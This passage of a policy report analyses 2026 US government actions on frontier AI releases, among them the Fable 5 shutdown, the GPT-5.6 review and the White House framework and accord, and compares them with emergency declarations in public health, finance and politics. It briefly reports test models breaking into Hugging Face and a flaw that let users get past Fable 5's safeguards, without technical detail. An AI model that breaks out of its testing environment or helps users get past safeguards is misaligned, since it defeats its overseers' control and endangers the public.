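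OpenAI complied, and the next day it gave around 20 companies access to the model. It wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government who they were. It objected to making such a process the "long-term default", arguing that delay keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after 13 days of limited access.

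People involved gave incompatible accounts of this outcome. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied, in Axios' July *Scoop* (2026), that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer or only delayed its release.

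The review also missed the most serious AI incident of the summer, which shows that an administration can overreach on releases and fail to act on internal testing in the same month. OpenAI's first internal alert about the models that later broke into Hugging Face came one day after the preview began. Officials were examining what customers might do with a finished product, and no agency had asked about the internal test that posed the danger.

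### The August framework and the September accord

Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on June 2, directed agencies to turn this kind of bargaining into a regular voluntary process. On August 4, officials showed companies the resulting framework. Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) reported its main terms from people briefed on the meetings. The framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with logs of everyone who used them. Several officials would take part, and no single office would be in charge.

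The companies were not allowed to scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory afterwards. One person told Axios for its September *Scoop* (2026) that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The final text also had no process for publicly reporting incidents, even though OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two weeks before the meeting.

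The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them after release. This spares academic researchers and small companies a burden, but a review before release would be most valuable for open models because nobody can recall them afterward. Anthropic's tests gave a small example of this gap, since one of the models that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's findings was Chinese and beyond the reach of any American review.

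Secrecy favors the companies that officials invited to take part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that other developers may decline to join because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. A company that knows the terms can also plan a release around them. The reasons for keeping the tests secret don't apply to the rest of the framework. On September 9, a coalition of policy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner could not establish whether it lets developers share models with foreign governments.

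The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on September 29, relies instead on commitments from AI companies. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. They promised four layers of oversight, including internal and outside audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

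The White House has since set deadlines for carrying out the accord. On December 3 it said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before those standards exist. An early audit could still catch a company that ignores its own policies, but auditors have an incentive to be lenient with a company that pays them. The accord is also voluntary, although the White House has considered making it binding.

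### Is this licensing in all but name?

Within a day of the order, a person familiar with events used the phrase "de facto licensing" to Axios and predicted that companies "will not screw with the White House". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later made the fullest case that the phrase is accurate. It argued that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps add up to one because officials now set the standards, decide who gets early access and determine when the public may use a model. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026).

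A licensing system requires people to get permission before they act and penalizes those who don't. Anthropic was subject to one for 18 days in June, when it needed a license to let any foreigner use its models. No law required OpenAI to get permission for GPT-5.6, but on June 13 an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. The process in the June executive order is voluntary in name but not very voluntary in practice, because Kessler, who administers it, has mentioned a penalty for staying out. When a congressman asked him in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path.

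But fear doesn't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic. Developers also benefit from government testing, which may find flaws their own staff missed. The framework doesn't restrict open models, and the September accord leaves most of the checking to the companies. The government has used export controls against a deployed model only once. Nobody will know how strong the implied threat is until a developer releases a powerful model over officials' objections, and none appears to have done so since June.

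The pressure is real, but "licensing" may be too generous a word for it, because a license protects its holder. A licensing agency has to apply some standard, give reasons for a refusal and usually hear an appeal, and it can't easily withdraw permission it has just given. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5 and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. Another source told Reuters that the government had approved it. Lutnick shut it down three days after the launch. Londoño, who dislikes licensing, argues that the informal version is worse because it has no clear standard and no way to dispute a decision. He is right on this point, and someone who wants strict controls on dangerous models could agree.

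The lack of rules also makes capture easier. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming one political party but not the other a "trusted partner" before an election, or holding back one company's model while releasing a competitor's. There is no sign that either has happened, though the list of partners and the criteria for joining it are secret. The think tank concedes that the June order may have been legitimate.

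### If the danger was real, and if it was not

If the flaw gave anyone who knew about it most of Mythos's hacking ability, the order would look justified and Anthropic's request for more details would look like dangerous stalling. Officials acted within a day of the warning, used the fastest law they had, restored access for defenders after two weeks and lifted the order once Anthropic had made repairs. An attack on hospitals or banks could kill people, which is worse than customers losing a few weeks of work to an unnecessary shutdown.

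If the flaw revealed nothing people couldn't get from other models, then the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, without properly checking the business partner's report it acted on. It would also have deprived defenders of a useful tool while attackers could still use the other models. Anthropic then had to accept closer supervision to get its product back.

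These two versions predict different facts, and the House members' letter of June 18 asked for many of them.

| Question | Expected if the danger was real | Expected if it was not | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could other models do the same? | No | Yes | Eight other models reproduced the one exploit in Anthropic's tests; the government has published no results |
| How much did the flaw unlock? | A wide range of Mythos's skills | A few tasks of little use to attackers | Anthropic says it was narrow; Amazon's report is unpublished |
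| Did government experts test the flaw before the letter? | Yes, if there was time | No, or they found little | Kessler cites the government's own evaluation but gives no date or findings |
| Did officials treat equally capable models alike? | Yes | Only Anthropic faced restrictions | OpenAI received a request, not an order, two weeks later |
| What repair did officials accept? | One that closed off the dangerous skills | A narrow patch, with promises attached | A classifier aimed at the reported technique, plus four commitments |
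| Had foreign spies used the models? | Account records would show it | No such records | One anonymously sourced report about a China-linked group |

The public evidence on the first two questions suggests that the flaw was minor. The repair supports this, because a filter aimed at one technique would be a poor fix for a general failure of the safeguards. Officials may have had classified evidence, particularly about China, that would change this assessment.

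The evidence for retaliation is thinner. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, as Rozenshtein notes, but Hegseth did not issue it. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about any model with Mythos's abilities, whoever made it. They treated OpenAI more gently, though it had also been more accommodating. The most likely explanation may be that frightened officials acted on a report they hadn't had time to understand. Floyd's standard judges an alarm by the evidence available at the time. By that standard, the officials could be excused for being wrong about the flaw but not for failing to check it, because they would have learned a good deal from a few hours of testing on other models.

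Even if the June order was an overreaction, the next one may be justified. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was probably right this time but expects that a company will someday insist that its model is fine and be "very, very wrong". Officials will then have to convince people who remember Fable 5 that the new model is dangerous. The Commerce Department could make that easier by publishing how Fable 5 and the other models performed on the same tasks, without revealing how anyone got past the safeguards.

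## What other fields show about emergency declarations

The US government has forced an AI model off the market only once, and one case can't show whether officials tend to raise the alarm too readily or too late. Health officials, financial regulators and heads of government have been declaring emergencies for decades, so researchers have been able to count some of their mistakes.

### The World Health Organization's global alarm

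The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. *Global Public Health Security* explains that a government must notify WHO within 24 hours if it judges that an event meets two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading abroad, and it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. Words like "serious" and "significant" leave as much to judgment as OpenAI's thresholds do. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) recommended more prescriptive criteria in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*.

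WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts. An objection from the country delays the process by only 48 hours, according to *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations*. The declaration compels very little. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* describes its main practical results as information for all member states, expert advice and temporary recommendations. Governments can do less or more than WHO recommends, and in 2014 dozens barred travelers from West Africa against its advice.

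WHO made its first emergency declaration on April 25, 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus. According to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, WHO's emergency committee proposed that countries watch more closely for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness. Critics later disputed a separate step, WHO's decision in June to raise its pandemic alert to the highest level, which activated several governments' contracts to buy vaccine. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness. In 2010 the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs and vaccines. WHO had also kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret. An outside review in 2011 criticized the secrecy but found no evidence of wrongdoing. The virus probably killed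 between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, roughly as many as ordinary seasonal flu. The danger was real, but officials overestimated it, and the secrecy made it much harder for them to show that they had done so honestly.

In 2014 WHO made the opposite mistake. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March, and by June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic out of control, which in Floyd's terms is when permission to take emergency measures becomes a duty. WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died, and the final toll was more than 11,000. Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained show that officials had worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. An independent panel called the delay unjustifiable. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*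 also attributes the delay partly to the criteria, which gave more weight to current case numbers than to a country's need for outside help, so a weak health system could be overwhelmed before the numbers looked alarming.

*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), a member's account, records that the 15-member committee met on January 22–23 and again on January 30, when WHO declared an emergency. Members had disagreed at the first meeting. An independent panel later concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency then, but it also called February 2020 a "lost month" because most governments waited to see what would happen. Many took strict measures only after March 11, when the director-general began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the regulations. An earlier declaration might have changed little,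 since the governments that needed to act were not yet convinced.

In July 2022 nine members of WHO's mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway, the first time anyone had done so without the committee's consensus. WHO then knew of about 16,000 cases and five deaths. The outbreak subsided within months, but vaccination and warnings may have helped to end it, so its decline doesn't show who was right. When a different strain spread in 2024, WHO declared an emergency a day after Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, had declared one for the continent. *Dealing with mpox in southeast Asia* criticizes WHO for not acting when Uganda, Kenya and other African countries reported cases that July. Having a second authority that can declare emergencies makes it less likely that one will go undeclared.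 *From PHEIC to PHECs* defends Africa CDC's power partly because the WHO committee's decisions have often drawn criticism.

Amendments that took effect in September 2025 add a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". It applies if a communicable disease is spreading widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and requires a faster and broader response. The United States rejected the amendments. The new tier gives "pandemic" a legal meaning, which it lacked in 2020, and lets WHO declare an emergency without going straight to the highest level. One official still decides, using their own judgment. In 2026 WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in the Congo but not over a deadly hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026), in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, point out that the two had similar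 early fatality rates but spread differently, and they count geopolitics among the factors that shape such decisions.

WHO has declared only nine such emergencies since 2009, and the reviews that followed concentrated on outbreaks that grew. Few people study the cases in which WHO was right not to declare an emergency. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* notes that some experts predicted in 2012 and 2013 that MERS, another coronavirus, would be declared an emergency, but it did not meet the requirements.

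### MetLife and the label "systemically important"

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate a company other than a bank if its distress could threaten U.S. financial stability. A designated company comes under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter rules. This resembles a capability designation for an AI model, because the company need not have done anything wrong or be in trouble. In 2013 and 2014, the council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife, the country's largest life insurer.

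MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer canceled its designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She found that the council had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but had instead assumed that MetLife was failing and asked what would follow. The council had also assumed that other firms would suffer heavy losses without properly estimating them, and had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018. By the end of that year the council had released the other three companies. GE Capital earned its release by selling most of its business, so the designation had at least made one firm less dangerous to others.

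Collyer was right to hold the council to its own guidance. But a duty to estimate the likelihood of a collapse is hard to meet when the danger is rare, and before 2008 few regulators would have thought AIG's failure likely. The same problem would arise if a developer challenged a finding that its model could cause a catastrophe, because evaluators can measure what a model does far better than they can predict whether someone will misuse it.

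MetLife has not collapsed since, as one would expect whether the designation was mistaken or the danger was real but unlikely. Banks provide an example of the opposite error, treating a dangerous firm as safe. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. Within days, regulators declared that its failure threatened the whole financial system, so that they could protect all of its depositors. Four designations and one lawsuit are too few to establish how often regulators err in either direction, but the lawsuit shows that a court can overturn a prediction of danger without deciding whether the danger exists.

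### States of emergency and democratic decline

A national state of emergency gives a head of government powers that normally belong to the legislature or the courts. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, its chance under an emergency would be 3.5%.

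Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) explains the method. Lührmann and Rooney measured decline with data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which draws on assessments by more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. They used these ratings to identify 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown, then compared the timing of the cases with records of emergencies, adjusting for economic development, inequality and other factors. With so few cases, the result depends a good deal on the details of the analysis. The first edition of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%.

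The causation could also run the other way. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts and the press may declare an emergency to help do so. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used Turkey's emergency after the failed coup of 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and close independent media, but he had been pressuring critics for years. A coup attempt or an economic crash might also cause both the emergency and the decline. Adjusting for a country's wealth does not account for a leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the problem in 2019, when they compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of serious illness and may also make it worse.

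Natural disasters offer a better test, because a president can't cause an earthquake to gain power. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt examined disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After allowing for the number of people affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, particularly the power to suspend basic rights. They concluded that governments were misusing those powers. That conclusion goes too far, because whether the government had declared an emergency made no significant difference. If the powers themselves caused the deaths, the effect should have been stronger where governments had declared one. Constitutions with sweeping emergency powers may instead be more common in countries whose governments handle disasters badly for other reasons.

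Constitutional design seems to affect how often leaders declare emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, counted at least 137 countries with one or more emergencies between 1985 and 2014. Where the constitution made it easy to declare an emergency, governments declared more of them over natural disasters, but not more over political turmoil. Requiring wide approval may therefore discourage the declarations least likely to be abused while doing little to stop a president facing turmoil. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocrats broke the rules more often than democratic leaders. Violations were also more likely where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because leaders skipped that step.

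These counts leave out undeclared emergencies. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's president, on Narendra Modi's initiative, issued so many orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. The counts also combine emergencies as different as floods and coups, while most powers over AI would apply to only a handful of companies. Suspending a chatbot would not let a government arrest journalists, so the 75% figure is a poor guide to the risk from AI emergency orders. The figure is more relevant to proposals that would let a president act against AI under a general state of emergency.

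### How many alarms were false

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, found only four genuine cases among 88 alleged false alarms, although critics often argue that precautionary regulation produces many. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. In those four cases, American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 because they expected a blight to return, required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, vaccinated people against swine flu in 1976, and held back food irradiation.

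The 1976 swine flu campaign shows how reasonable people can raise a false alarm. That January, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and every new strain scientists had seen before had been followed by a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed his idea. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials stopped the campaign over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what scientists knew, which is fair, but stockpiling would have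 kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the harm.

Hansen and Tickner classified the other 84 cases as follows:

| Classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the suspected risk | 11 |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |

They concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Their numbers don't support so strong a claim. Of the 32 cases they considered settled, four, or one in eight, were false alarms and 28 were real risks. Another 32 risks were disputed. If all of those turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on each of them, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28. The analysis first appeared in a journal article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing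 Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the article used questionable criteria and labeled many highly uncertain risks as "real".

The choice of cases is also a problem. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, who had picked well-known controversies to make a point. Such a list should contain many false alarms, which makes the low count more impressive, but it leaves out minor rules that nobody wrote about. Hansen and Tickner had no comparable list of missed dangers. The agency's earlier volume covered missed dangers that its editors had selected, so dividing one count by the other can't produce a rate.

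The definition excludes alarms that did harm without official action. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Many British parents stopped vaccinating their children, but the case does not count as a false alarm because regulators never restricted the vaccine. In a critique published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance misreports how Hansen and Tickner classified this case but rightly objects to the definition. People act on warnings without waiting for an order, as Anthropic's customers did when they questioned their contracts after Hegseth's announcement.

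Counting warnings whether or not regulators had acted on them gives a much higher share of false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971, taken from an earlier researcher's collection. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were more often right than those from officials or campaigners, while heavy publicity didn't indicate whether a warning was right. This mildly supports judging AI companies' warnings by their test results and ignoring the publicity, although the scientists in Mazur's cases usually didn't sell the product they were warning about.

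### Threats to all of humanity

In his 2023 dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why governments so often fail to act against threats to human survival. He compared ten attempts at macrosecuritization, in which speakers present an issue as a threat to all of humanity. The issues included nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone layer, climate change, the loss of species and AI. He counts an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of an existential threat and offers a way out, but states don't do enough to reduce the danger. In his abstract, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he identifies consensus or rivalry among the great powers as the central factor.

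Sears argues that appeals to protect humanity compete with appeals to protect the nation, and that the two call for incompatible measures. To protect humanity from a weapon, governments would have to accept limits, inspections and some loss of sovereignty, whereas to protect the nation they would build the weapon first and keep their work secret. No world government can act for humanity, so the great powers have to agree, and each is reluctant to hold back unless it trusts the others to do the same. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. Both knew the bomb was dangerous, but they were more afraid of giving the other an advantage. Governments did cooperate to protect the ozone layer, since none could gain a military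 advantage by destroying it. In 1987 the major powers agreed to limit the chemicals responsible for the damage.

The comparison has the same weakness as the studies of emergencies. Governments that already distrust each other will both talk about national security and refuse to cooperate, so their rivalry may explain both the talk and the failure. The ozone problem was also cheaper to solve than most, because industry could develop substitutes. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that states are also reluctant to give up nuclear weapons because they need a stable sense of identity. Ten cases are too few to separate these causes.

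Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, objects that Sears takes a largely positive view of security as a way to raise the urgency of such threats. The objection has force because an emergency declared for all of humanity would still give exceptional powers to particular people. A country that thought the alarm false would struggle to appeal, since the great powers that agreed on the emergency would also enforce it.

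In the summer of 2024 Gideon Futerman applied Sears's work to AI in a reply to *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had published that June. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would surpass humans within the decade and that the US government would take over its development in a secret national project. He wrote that America had to stay ahead of China. Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to foresee. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity", and said that this kind of appeal to national security had defeated cooperation in Sears's cases. He warned that once officials believed survival depended on winning, they would treat safety work as a distraction and shut out scientists who disagreed. He also warned that if a rival expected American AI to defeat its nuclear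 deterrent, as Aschenbrenner thought possible, it would have a reason to attack before the system was ready.

Readers who defended Aschenbrenner said that Futerman treated a problem of incentives as a choice between stories. Aschenbrenner had rejected a treaty as unstable because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. He also thought that a lead of a year or two would give America time to pause and make its systems safe, but a lead of two months would not. On this view, the appeal to national security serves humanity. Futerman conceded that he had overlooked the passage on treaties, but answered that a leading country may not slow down, noting that the United States finished the atomic bomb after Germany's project had failed. He added that even if a treaty would be unstable, governments could still regulate AI through ordinary politics.

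That last answer is Futerman's best, because it doesn't depend on the great powers trusting each other. Aschenbrenner's defenders are right that better language would not remove a real military advantage. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments could detect a secret project in time and whether the leader would use its lead for safety. Sears's cases don't provide enough evidence to answer either question for AI. But American law favors the national security choice, because IEEPA and export controls are both aimed at foreign threats.

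### Why the records disagree

The studies of national emergencies suggest that overreach is more common than failure to act. Sears's cases and those of Hansen and Tickner suggest the opposite. WHO's record is mixed, though its delay over Ebola probably did more harm than its haste over influenza. There are too few financial cases to tell which error is more common.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their cases. A study of declared emergencies leaves out those that leaders should have declared but didn't, so it can show overreach but not failure to act. Sears started from threats he considered plausible, so his cases included few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of overreach and kept only those they could prove. To compare the two errors fairly, a researcher would have to collect warnings before anyone knew how they would turn out, then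 follow all of them. Mazur came closest to doing this, and his 18 valid warnings and 13 mistaken ones are also the nearest to an even split.

The declaring authorities also have different incentives. A president who declares an emergency gains power, while WHO's director-general gains very little and may offend governments whose cooperation the organization needs. These incentives should lead presidents to declare too often and directors-general too late, which is roughly what the records suggest. The same is true in AI, where an official who can suspend a model gains influence over its developer, as the June order showed, while a company that reports its own accident mostly creates trouble for itself. The more likely error is therefore overreach in government orders and failure to act in companies' incident reports.

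## Text analyses, surveys and experiments on who raises the alarm and who accepts it

Researchers have studied who raises alarms about AI mostly through official documents, and whether people believe those alarms through surveys and experiments. The surveys and experiments have mostly measured how worried people are, which doesn't reliably show what powers they would let an official use.

### How governments write about safety

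Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked why governments that all talk about safety and risk have written such different rules. They compared policy documents issued by the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Their program moved through the texts in overlapping windows of 15 words and recorded which terms appeared together. It then scored each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would by chance:

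NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. Suppose "safety" appears in 10% of windows and "robustness" in 5%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.5% of windows. If they appear together in 2%, the score is log 4 / log 50, or about 0.35. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

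Guo and Zhang also drew a network of the terms for each government. They measured which term had the most links and which terms were linked to other well-connected terms.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms linked to other well-connected terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
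| Term closest to "safety" (NPMI) | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb society. If they are right, a treaty on sharing "AI safety incidents" could lead the EU to report injuries, the United States to report malfunctions, and China to report rumors spread by chatbots.

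The European result has good support, since "health" appears in 975 windows and "safety" appears in 715 of those. The American result lacks such support, because "robustness" appears in only 15 windows. A single use of a word falls in 15 overlapping windows, so the American texts seem to contain "robustness" about once. The same is true of "reliability", the next closest term. NPMI tends to give rare words high scores, so these two words can't support a claim about how a whole country thinks of safety. The published scores also imply that the American texts yielded only about 2,000 windows, compared with roughly 7,400 for the EU.

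Language and genre explain some of the other differences. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese texts tend to merge the two whatever their writers believe. The AI Act is largely a product-safety law, while Biden's order instructed agencies that deal with schools, jobs and banks. Comparing documents of the same kind would be a fairer test. President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, so the American results partly describe an abandoned policy.

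### What word patterns leave out

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts set out an ideal and that officials may act differently. The problem is worse for emergency powers, because a few words can grant a very strong power. In the EU network, conformity assessments and notified bodies (the organizations that certify products) look like the center of authority, but the Commission can order the recall of a general-purpose model under Article 93 without involving either. In the United States, a study of official documents could easily miss both the unpublished letter the Commerce Department used to shut down Fable 5 and the NSA's classified threshold for a covered frontier model.

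Word patterns are better evidence of what officials associate with danger, and so perhaps of what they will notice. For example, an agency that associates safety with health may be slow to treat the theft of an AI model as a safety problem.

Jakaria's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* examined 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025 and found that they present AI as an opportunity, a risk and an object of control. This result was almost inevitable, because Jakaria chose the documents to balance optimistic, critical and regulatory views and coded them using the same three categories the study reports as its finding. The study is useful as a catalog of arguments about subjects from biased medical software to autonomous weapons, but it can't show which arguments are most common or which ones changed policy.

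Most of the risks in Jakaria's catalog, such as job losses and disinformation, don't threaten anyone's survival. They are closer to Corry's idea of a risk, which calls for lasting precautions, than to the Copenhagen School's idea of a security threat. To study securitization itself, a researcher would have to record who gave each warning, what power they asked for and whether they got it.

### Renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

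Text analyses that count words will be harder to do after the executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

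In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds at nearly everything. The order instead uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Federal agencies should therefore now use the term "Super Intelligence" for any such system, including a spam filter.

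The order does not change any law. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that it applies only to nonstatutory documents such as letters, websites and reports, and that nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of the new term, but only Congress can put a definition into a statute.

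Federal agencies don't consistently use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on a State Department page about the AI supply chain, and "AI" in the names of six of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence. Governor Newsom has told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

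The new name is not a securitizing move, because the White House justified it by the technology's promise and not by a danger. Trump said on December 4 that AI "might be too super" at times and that people should be a little careful, but he asked for no power to deal with it. The name will complicate research, because federal documents will mention super intelligence far more often even if no official has become more worried. Lawmakers who want to restrict superintelligence in the industry's sense will also have to define it carefully, since the executive branch now uses nearly the same word for ordinary software.

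### Testing whether extinction warnings distract people

Many critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

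Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read none. All participants then rated what AI could do, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter. The table shows how ratings changed among people who had read about existential risks. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

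| Rating | First experiment to measure it | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more plausible, with a rise of 0.28, or 7% of the scale's range. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

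The best evidence for distraction is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The larger June experiment did not replicate this fall. Its estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

This is good evidence about individual readers, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is much weaker evidence about institutions, because it leaves open how existential warnings affect political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. A committee with ten hours for hearings has to choose how to divide them between extinction and deepfakes, even if its members worry about both.

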